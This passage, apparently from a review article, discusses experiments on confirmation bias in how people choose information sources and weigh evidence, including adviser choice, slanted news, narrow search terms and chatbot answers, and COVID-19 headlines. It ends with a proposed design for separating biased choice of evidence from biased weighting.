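Choosing the adviser who leans towards the more likely colour is correct when advisers give false reports, so it isn't evidence of bias there, but the same choice reduces accuracy when advisers withhold evidence. Comparing the two cases can therefore distinguish people who understand the problem from those who always pick the adviser on their own side and those who always pick the opposed one.

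Participants chose the better adviser 64% of the time when advisers made false reports, but only 52% of the time, close to chance, when advisers withheld evidence. They had understood the instructions, because they chose correctly 89% of the time in two control problems where both advisers leaned the same way and one was clearly more informative.

Most participants (70%) followed one of four rules in at least ten of their twelve choices. Only about 8% of simulated participants who chose at random fit a rule that closely.

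| Rule | Choice with false reports | Choice with withheld evidence | Share of those matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Adviser on own side | Opposed adviser | 35% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Adviser on own side | Adviser on own side | 35% |
| Contradiction-seeking | Opposed adviser | Opposed adviser | 17% |
| Certainty-seeking | Opposed adviser | Adviser on own side | 13% |

Certainty-seekers picked the adviser more likely to settle the matter beyond doubt. About a quarter of all participants were confirmation-seekers, and 30% matched no rule. The 2021 journal version also reports strong evidence of confirmation-seeking and weaker evidence of contradiction-seeking.

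This is good evidence that participants chose information in a biased way, because the adviser they favoured was measurably worse. The usual explanations don't apply, because participants had no reason to care whether a ball was green, the likelier colour kept changing, and they knew how accurate the advisers were, so they didn't need to judge accuracy by whether an adviser agreed with them.

People avoided the better advisers even though they could use them. In half of the sessions, participants also received advisers they had not chosen and said how they would respond to each message. People of every type guessed considerably better with the more informative adviser. Confirmation-seekers achieved 41% of the possible improvement in guessing, and would have achieved 77% if they had picked the better adviser every time. Their beliefs didn't explain their choices, since even those whose own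 stated probabilities implied that the opposed adviser was more useful kept choosing the other one.

Participants seem to have made an honest mistake. Charness and colleagues asked them to write advice for future participants, with a bonus for the most useful. Confirmation-seekers often recommended the adviser who was most accurate about the more common colour, because that colour was most likely to come up. But someone who would guess that colour anyway gains little by hearing it confirmed. Contradiction-seekers recommended learning about the rarer colour, but overlooked that a false report of it could mislead them. People who did well on reasoning tests were more likely to choose optimally. In the top quarter of scorers, 52% followed the optimal rule and 14% sought confirmation. In the bottom quarter, 13% followed the optimal rule and 30% sought confirmation.

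All four types, including the confirmation-seekers, responded too little to signals overall but gave more weight to those that contradicted the prior than to those that supported it. Base-rate neglect could produce part of that difference. Even so, the results don't suggest that people who choose agreeable sources must also discount disagreeable evidence.

### A more reliable opponent

Sources often differ in reliability as well as in which side they favour. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, varied both in an online experiment with 201 Americans. Participants guessed the colour of a ball from an urn with more blue balls than red, after consulting either a Blue or a Red expert. An expert who knew the colour reported it truthfully, and an expert who did not know it named his own colour. The Blue expert was therefore always right when the ball was blue, and his error rate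 is the share of red balls that he called blue. Likewise, the Red expert was always right when the ball was red, and his error rate is the share of blue balls that he called red.

The researchers show that the opposed expert is the better choice only if

opposed expert's error rate < (probability of the less likely colour / probability of the likelier colour) × agreeing expert's error rate

In the earlier example, the prior is 70% and the source that agrees has an error rate of 50%, so the opposed source would need an error rate below 21%. The table shows the results of the researchers' formulas for their four conditions, alongside what participants chose.

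| Chance of blue | Error rate: Blue / Red expert | Best accuracy: Blue / Red expert | Chose the Blue expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% / 50% | 80% / 70% | 66% |
| 80% | 50% / 50% | 90% / 80% | 70% |
| 60% | 70% / 30% | 72% / 82% | 24% |
| 80% | 70% / 30% | 86% / 80% | 24% |

When the experts were equally reliable, most people chose the Blue expert, who agreed with them. This was the right decision, though a researcher who counted only how often people chose the agreeing expert would have called it confirmation bias. Participants erred in about a third of cases by consulting the opposed expert. In the bottom row, 76% chose the more reliable Red expert, although he was useless to them because blue was still more likely even after he said "red".

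People appear to have followed the more reliable expert and paid little attention to the prior, since raising it from 60% to 80% made no detectable difference to their choices. Montanari and Nunnari attribute this partly to base-rate neglect and partly to a rule of thumb, "listen to the most reliable source". Base-rate neglect would have to be severe to explain the choices by itself. To prefer the Red expert in the bottom row, a participant would have to give the prior a weight below about 0.61, treating 80% as if it were less than 70%. Chan and colleagues found milder neglect in their experiment.

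The researchers also consider whether a preference for certainty explains participants' choices. The Red expert is certainly right when he says "blue". In the bottom row he says it 56% of the time, while the Blue expert gives a conclusive "red" only 6% of the time. But the Red expert was more likely to give a conclusive answer in all four conditions, and most people did not choose him when the two were equally reliable. Participants also ignored a conclusive "red" from the Blue expert 17% of the time, which is hard to explain if they were seeking certainty.

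In the bottom row, participants guessed correctly 3.4 percentage points less often than if they had always said "blue" (standard error 3.9 points). This doesn't establish that consulting an expert made them worse off, but it suggests that they gained little from it, although the best choice of expert would have added 6 points on average. They lost this accuracy by listening too much to the other side, which is the opposite of confirmation bias.

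### Demand for slanted news

Readers of real news seldom know how accurate an outlet is, and they may care about more than accuracy. Montanari and Nunnari mention two economic theories that offer further reasons for choosing agreeable sources. In one, by Mullainathan and Shleifer, people enjoy news that fits their beliefs. In the other, by Gentzkow and Shapiro, people take disagreement as a sign of a poor source and turn to outlets they consider more accurate.

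Chopra, Haaland and Roth tried to separate people's preference for news they agree with from their concern for accuracy in *The Demand for News*, a set of experiments with American voters. They changed what voters believed about an outlet's slant, then offered them a newsletter with its articles. Right-wing voters wanted the newsletter less if they learned the outlet leaned left, but not if they learned it leaned right. Left-wing voters showed the reverse pattern.

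Someone who wanted only accurate news should want less of an outlet's news whenever its slant removes useful information, whichever side it favours. People tolerated slant towards their own side, which suggests that they enjoyed agreement enough to accept less accuracy. But they may also have thought that little accuracy was lost. The experiments with advisers show that a source with an agreeable slant can still be very informative if it would report decisive news against its own side, but is much less informative if it would leave that news out. Readers rarely have the figures they would need to tell which kind of outlet they are reading.

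### Search terms that contain the answer

People can also select one-sided evidence by how they word a question, even if they don't choose a source. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, investigated this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They argue that people type search terms that reflect what they already think, and that search engines, which are designed to return relevant results, show them results that match those terms.

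In one study, 768 people gave their opinions on six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and bitcoin, and wrote a search term for learning more. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Most terms were neutral, with between 9% and 34% leaning one way or the other, depending on the topic. The correlation between people's opinions and the direction of their terms was weak, from 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 when another 713 people searched for the health effects of a food or drink they had chosen themselves. Only 8% of this second group said they had wanted to confirm their belief, and excluding that 8% barely changed the result.

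The researchers randomly assigned people one-sided search terms to measure the effect on their opinions. In six studies with 1,658 people, half searched Google for one side of a question, such as "nuclear energy is good", and half for the other. Afterwards, the two groups' opinions differed in the direction of their search terms on every topic, by between 0.29 and 1.39 standard deviations. When 251 other people saw identical results on caffeine under different search terms, their opinions did not differ, so the wording itself was not responsible.

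The searchers knew which term they had used and could have allowed for the evidence it left out, but evidently did not do so fully. Search terms also affected a small practical decision. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits took home a caffeinated energy drink instead of a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

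Chatbots produced similar effects. People who read ChatGPT 3.5's answers to questions leaning in opposite directions on petrol prices, crime or nuclear energy ended up with beliefs about half a standard deviation apart, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. A GPT-4 version of Microsoft's Bing search engine sometimes rewrote a leaning query as a neutral one, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but the effect still appeared for questions about caffeine. Both systems are now old, so the size of the effect may differ with current ones.

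Assigned search terms exaggerate what happens when people search freely, since most people choose neutral words. A study with 751 people gives a better idea of the everyday effect. Everyone stated an opinion about caffeine and wrote a search term. Half then searched with their own term and half with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Opinions before the search predicted opinions afterwards with a coefficient of 0.64 among those who used their own term and 0.55 among those who used the balanced one (p = 0.029 for the difference). The direction of the term accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. Narrow searching helped opinions persist, but they persisted mostly for other reasons, including people's existing knowledge of caffeine, which is a good reason to keep an opinion.

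Leung and Urminsky also tested remedies. Asking people to search a second time did not help. Asking them beforehand to imagine how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs roughly halved the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87. The researchers then built a search engine that secretly replaced the results for a person's own term with more balanced ones, or mixed the two. They also built a chatbot instructed to give several perspectives. In a test with 770 people, those who saw balanced search results had a more favourable view of how thinking abilities change with age than those who saw results for their own terms (3.88 compared with 3.28). The chatbot had a similar effect on 793 others. Participants found the broader results and answers just as useful and relevant.

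However, broad search results can change the average opinion without reducing confirmation bias. If the results for people's own search terms were mostly pessimistic, balanced results would make everyone more optimistic, including people who were already too optimistic. To show that broad results counteract confirmation bias, researchers need evidence that these results bring people with different prior opinions closer together, as they did to a modest degree in the caffeine study with 751 people. None of these studies measured whether opinions became more accurate.

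*Can “Googling” correct misbelief* studied belief in false claims about South Koreans and Korean residents of Japan, so participants' answers could be compared with a correct one. Searching online made people less likely, on average, to believe the claims. The improvement came from those whose attitudes already inclined them to believe the claims, and the tests did not support confirmation bias in searching. But participants were told to judge whether a statement was "objectively true or false", which may have made them search more even-handedly than they would have on their own.

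## Separating the choice of evidence from its weighting

Suppose a woman who is 70% sure of a claim reads some reports about it, each as strong as one ball from the 7:3 urns, and ends up 84.5% sure. She may have picked two reports for the claim and one against, and given each its full weight. Or she may have read two on each side and given the contrary ones half their weight. Her final belief is the same either way, so it cannot show whether she was biased in choosing the reports or in weighing them.

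*Hedonism as a motive for information search* reports that people who sought positively biased information formed more positive beliefs and held them with more confidence. The information they found could explain this, but so could giving good news extra weight. Recording what each person read only partly separates these explanations, because people who pick agreeable reports may hold their beliefs more firmly than they admit. They would then respond less to contrary reports even if they weighed them correctly.

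### Two ways to break the link

One remedy is to ask people which evidence they want and then assign it at random. Some people then receive evidence they would have avoided, and the researcher can see how they respond to it. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) traces such designs to Rücker, who in 1989 combined free choice and random assignment in a two-stage trial. But people need a reason to state their real preference, and *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) criticises some earlier designs for overlooking this. A simple solution is to make people more likely, but not certain, to get what they ask for.

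The other remedy is to let people choose their evidence in one condition and give them a fixed sample in another. If beliefs change in response to the evidence in the same way in both conditions, choosing the evidence has not changed how people weigh it.

### Looking longer at the chosen patch

Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022) used the second remedy. In their first experiment, 28 people saw two patches of dots for 0.7 seconds each, said which had more dots, and rated their confidence. They then had four seconds to look at the patches again, one at a time, switching between them as often as they liked. Finally they chose again and gave a new confidence rating. Each person did this 200 times, and the researchers adjusted the difficulty to keep accuracy near 70%.

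People spent more of the four seconds on the patch they had chosen, especially when they were confident in their choice. The more time they spent on it, the less often they changed their minds.

The second experiment, with 18 people, used an eye tracker so that a patch's dots appeared only while the person looked at it. In one session, people chose how long to view each patch. In the other, the experimenter set the times. Both patches were shown equally long on a third of those trials, and one was shown three times as long as the other on the rest. With free viewing, an increase of one standard deviation in the time spent on the chosen patch was associated with about 75% lower odds of changing one's mind. With fixed viewing, the odds were only about 9% lower, and the researchers concluded that viewing time had no effect.

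They also fitted a model in which a person counts all the dots in a patch while looking at it, but only a fraction γ of them while looking at the other patch. A γ of 1 means viewing time makes no difference. The average γ was 0.81 with free viewing and 0.98 with fixed viewing. If both patches hold 50 dots and someone spends 60% of the time looking at the left patch, a γ of 0.81 makes it seem to have about two more dots than the right. Some of the model's estimates did not converge for 7 of the 18 people, but the difference in γ remained when those people were excluded.

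The researchers conclude that unequal viewing time affects later choices only when people control it themselves. Another explanation is that viewing time never affected the choices. A person's opinion keeps developing during the second look, so if she glances at both patches and the left one again seems fuller, she may look at it longer and then choose it. Her viewing time would then predict her choice without causing it, and the link would disappear when the experimenter set the times.

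Reviewers of *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* raised a version of this objection, suggesting that viewing time might simply reflect how sure people were. Kaanders and colleagues replied that viewing time should then predict confidence in the second choice, which it did in the first experiment but not in the second. In a later correction, they explained that they had standardised some viewing times wrongly. The corrected analysis found the relationship in both experiments, so their reply no longer holds. The correction left the main results intact, but the corrected article's discussion still includes the claim that the second experiment showed no such relationship.

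The researchers also marked the chosen patch throughout each trial, with a green tick in the first experiment and a coloured circle in the second, so that people would not have to remember their choice. They acknowledge that the mark may have affected where people looked. If it only attracted people's gaze, that would not easily explain why the preference grew with confidence. Marking a patch at random would show how much the mark contributes.

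The samples were small, although each person completed many trials. In the second experiment, the researchers also dropped every trial in which the second look lasted three seconds, a third of the design. They had found that three seconds gave people too little time to look at each patch more than once.

It is also uncertain whether looking longer at the chosen patch was a mistake. Reviewers pointed out that people estimate large numbers less precisely, so looking longer at the fuller patch could improve the comparison. If the error grows in proportion to the number of dots, the best split of viewing time for patches of 55 and 50 dots is about 52% to 48%, which would justify only a slight preference. The researchers found no sign that the number of dots determined how long people looked at each patch. In one of their earlier experiments, people asked to pick the patch with fewer dots still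 looked longer at the one they picked. A preference for studying the fuller patch cannot explain that result.

Accuracy on the second choice was 77% with free viewing and 75% with fixed viewing, a difference that could easily be chance. Letting people choose what to view therefore did not measurably reduce their accuracy. But the fixed viewing times were also unequal on two thirds of trials, so this comparison does not show how well people would have done with equal viewing. The experiment shows that people preferred to look at the patch they had chosen, but not that their choice of evidence was biased.

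The researchers propose an explanation for the preference: people treat their first choice as extra evidence. In their model, a person begins the second look with a belief that combines what she concluded from the dots with what she would conclude from knowing only which patch she chose. Suppose first choices are right 70% of the time and she weighs the two equally. If the dots left her 60% sure, she begins the second look 65% sure and spends more time on the patch she thinks is fuller. If the dots left her 90% sure, she begins 80% sure, so the same error can also make a confident person less sure.

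### Viewing time and the weight of evidence

The null result with fixed viewing does not necessarily contradict the experiments that found biased weighting of supplied evidence, because the fixed-viewing session varied how long each patch stayed visible, while those experiments varied whether the later evidence agreed with the first choice. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, discs that agreed with an earlier choice counted for more, and *Confirmation bias in the utilization of others’ opinion strength* (Kappes, Harvey and colleagues, 2020) found something similar for other people's opinions about house prices.

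A longer look at the chosen patch gives a better estimate of how many dots it holds, but that estimate may be lower than expected, so the extra evidence does not necessarily favour the choice. An unbiased viewer would therefore have no reason to keep her first answer merely because the experimenter had shown her that patch for longer, and would produce the null result. A viewer who discounted contrary evidence could produce it too, because the analysis did not compare the weights given to agreeing and contrary evidence, so the two sets of results are compatible.

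In *Controllability boosts neural and cognitive signatures of changes-of-mind in uncertain environments* (2022), Rouault, Weiss and colleagues tested more directly whether being in control affects how people use evidence. Their 33 participants saw sequences of two to eight tilted bars drawn from one of two overlapping categories. In one condition, they reported which category the computer was drawing from. In the other, they tried to draw from a given category themselves by working out which response produced it. The correct answer changed from time to time in both conditions, and the researchers closely matched the bars between them.

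People switched their answer on 32% of trials as observers and on 22% when they were in control. When in control, they needed more contrary evidence before switching. Their answers were about equally sensitive to the strength of the evidence in both conditions, with the data favouring no difference by roughly three to one. Control therefore seems to have given people a stronger starting preference for their current answer, much like an overweighted prior or a habit of repeating choices. Accuracy was slightly higher with control (82% against 78%).

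### Optimistic and pessimistic headlines

Faia, Fuster and colleagues (2021), in *Biases in Information Selection and Processing*, applied the first remedy to news about COVID-19. They ran two surveys in the United States in May 2020, with 4,011 respondents in all. In the first, 2,440 people estimated how likely it was that unemployment would exceed 20% by the end of the year and that deaths would exceed 200,000. These respondents then chose to read about either health or the economy, and picked an optimistic or a pessimistic headline on that subject. Half received the article they had picked and half received the other one. Everyone then gave new estimates.

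Pessimists tended to prefer pessimistic headlines. A one-standard-deviation increase in pessimism raised the chance of choosing the pessimistic one by 6 percentage points for health and 9 for the economy. People who were more worried did not seek out cheerful news, so wishful thinking does not explain their choices.

Readers who received the article they had picked also rated it 0.4 points more informative and 0.6 points more reliable on seven-point scales, and they spent $4.51 more of a $50 budget on advertising its source. Because chance determined who received their preferred article, these differences are sound evidence that people judge an article more favourably when it is the one they wanted. But this need not be bias, since someone may reasonably trust a report more because it fits what she already believes.

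The evidence on belief is harder to interpret. Faia and colleagues compared how much pessimistic and optimistic articles raised readers' estimates of unemployment and deaths. They estimated that the difference between the two was 4.2 to 11.3 percentage points larger when readers had received the article they preferred, and concluded that people discount articles they did not want. The journal version, *Biases in Information Selection and Processing* (2024), keeps that conclusion.

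However, everyone who received a preferred pessimistic article had picked the pessimistic headline, and everyone who received a preferred optimistic article had picked the optimistic one, so the estimate compares different kinds of people. It equals twice the average difference in revision between those who picked pessimistic headlines and those who picked optimistic ones, whichever article they read. The table rearranges the published coefficients to separate this difference from the effect of the article itself. All figures are in percentage points.

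| Subject read about, and belief | Effect of the pessimistic article on those who picked it | Effect of the pessimistic article on those who picked the optimistic one | Difference between the two kinds of reader, averaged over articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health: high unemployment | +2.1 | +2.4 | 2.3 |
| Health: many deaths | +1.1 | +1.7 | 2.1 |
| Economy: high unemployment | +6.2 | +3.7 | 5.7 |
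| Economy: many deaths | −1.3 | −0.6 | 3.9 |

The two middle columns compare the pessimistic article with the optimistic one among similar people. Random assignment protects both of these comparisons, but not the one in the last column. Biased weighting would produce a difference there, but so would noise in the first answers. Suppose two people both say 55%, although one believes 50% and the other 60%. The second is more likely to pick the pessimistic headline. If both answer more accurately the next time, their answers will move apart even if they have read nothing. The regressions controlled for people's first answers, but not for errors in those answers.

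Because the survey had no group that read no article, it cannot measure this drift or separate it from discounting. If there was no drift, the first row implies that preferred articles moved people by 2.3 points and unwanted ones not at all. The other three rows would then imply that unwanted articles moved people in the opposite direction to the evidence in them, which randomised studies of political evidence have seldom found. Drift therefore probably accounts for some of the apparent discounting, though the estimates are too noisy to say how much.

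The second survey separated the two steps by varying when people learned where an article came from. All 1,571 respondents received the article they picked, either an optimistic one from *The New York Times* or a pessimistic one from Fox News. Some never learned the source, some learned it after choosing, and some knew it beforehand. Learning the source after choosing could affect how people used the article but not which one they picked.

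The source had a large effect on choice. Liberals were about 8 or 9 percentage points more likely than others to pick the pessimistic article when its source was hidden, but 16 to 18 points less likely when they knew it came from Fox News. People's pessimism stopped predicting their choice once they knew the source, which Faia and colleagues describe as eliminating the role of prior beliefs. That is too strong, because the drop in pessimism's influence was no longer statistically clear once the analysis also allowed liberals to respond differently to the source.

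Learning the source after choosing made little detectable difference to how people revised their beliefs. For liberals with the pessimistic article, the estimated extra effects on three beliefs ranged from −1.3 to 1.8 points, but the standard errors were about 4, so the survey could have missed a sizeable effect. Liberals who learned that their pessimistic article came from Fox News did spend $16.90 less on advertising it, so people can evidently think less of a source without giving its news noticeably less weight.

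### When the preferred report deserves more weight

People may have good reasons to respond more to evidence they prefer, even when it is randomly assigned. In *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update*, Lin and Tung (2025) asked 1,066 people in Taiwan to rank five COVID-19 vaccines by how much they wanted to read about each. Participants also said how many of their top three they would read about. They knew that their answers would make them more likely to see the reports they ranked highly, but chance determined which reports they saw.

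Lin and Tung found that people preferred to read about vaccines they already thought effective, and that they changed their beliefs more after reading a report they had asked for. The difference in belief change remained after accounting for how far the report differed from the earlier belief. Lin and Tung see this behavior as rational, because people look for information that might affect a decision and have little use for details of a vaccine they would refuse anyway.

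Here people chose only the subject of a report, so a report on a vaccine they favoured could still be disappointing. Someone may also ask for a report because she knows little about its subject, in which case reading it should change her mind more.

People who are assigned evidence can still choose how closely to read it. *Belief patterns with information processing* presents a model in which people's beliefs can diverge after they receive the same evidence, because careful reading takes effort. In the first COVID-19 survey, readers were about 5 percentage points more likely to identify their article's headline afterwards if they had been given the article they wanted, so some of the apparent discounting may have been skimming.

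### A design that measures both steps

Short messages from sources of known accuracy avoid most of these problems. Participants first state how likely A is to be true rather than B. They then choose between the two sources from the earlier example about withheld evidence, one leaning towards A and the other towards B. Each source reveals the truth 70% of the time when the truth matches its leaning and 30% of the time when it doesn't. The rest of the time, it sends no message.

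After everyone has picked a source, they are randomly divided into three groups. The free group hears from the source they picked, the assigned group hears from a source chosen by coin toss, and the third group hears from neither. Everyone then states their belief again. Because people pick before they know their group, they have a reason to pick the source they want.

| Comparison | What it identifies |
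|---|---|
| The source people picked and the more informative one, in all groups | Biased choice of evidence |
| Responses to confirming and disconfirming messages, in the assigned group | Biased weighting |
| The free group and those in the assigned group who happened to get the source they picked | Whether picking a source changes the weight people give it |
| First and second answers in the group that heard nothing | Drift and noise in stated beliefs |

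The researcher can also work out how much of a final gap in belief comes from choosing evidence and how much from weighing it. Suppose supporters of A start with a 70% belief in A and opponents with 30%, and everyone picks the source on their own side, which is the less informative one for both groups. If that source reports nothing, this counts against the view of the person who chose it, and should take a supporter from 70% to 50%, as in the earlier example.

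If A is true and everyone follows Bayes' rule, the average supporter in the free group ends at 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50%, or 85%. The average opponent ends at 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 50%, or 65%, so the gap is 20 points. The table shows this gap and three others, each of which is the same size whether A or B is true. In the second row, people accept any definite report but give silence only half its weight when it counts against their view.

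| How people weigh the messages | Gap if a coin picks the source | Gap if people pick it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 17.2 points | 20.0 points |
| Half weight on disconfirming silence | 22.5 points | 30.4 points |

The researcher observes the second row directly, in the assigned and free groups. The first row comes from applying Bayes' rule to the same people's stated priors and the messages they received. Of the final 30.4-point gap, 17.2 points would remain without any bias, because people started far apart and one message is not always enough to bring them together. The other 13.2 points come from the two biases.

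Biased choice alone adds 2.8 points and biased weighting alone adds 5.2. The remaining 5.2 appear only when the same people do both, because they underweight silence from a source on their own side. Splitting that shared part equally attributes 5.4 points to choice and 7.8 to weighting, but an equal split is only a convention. Reporting the shared part separately is more informative, since correcting either bias would remove it.
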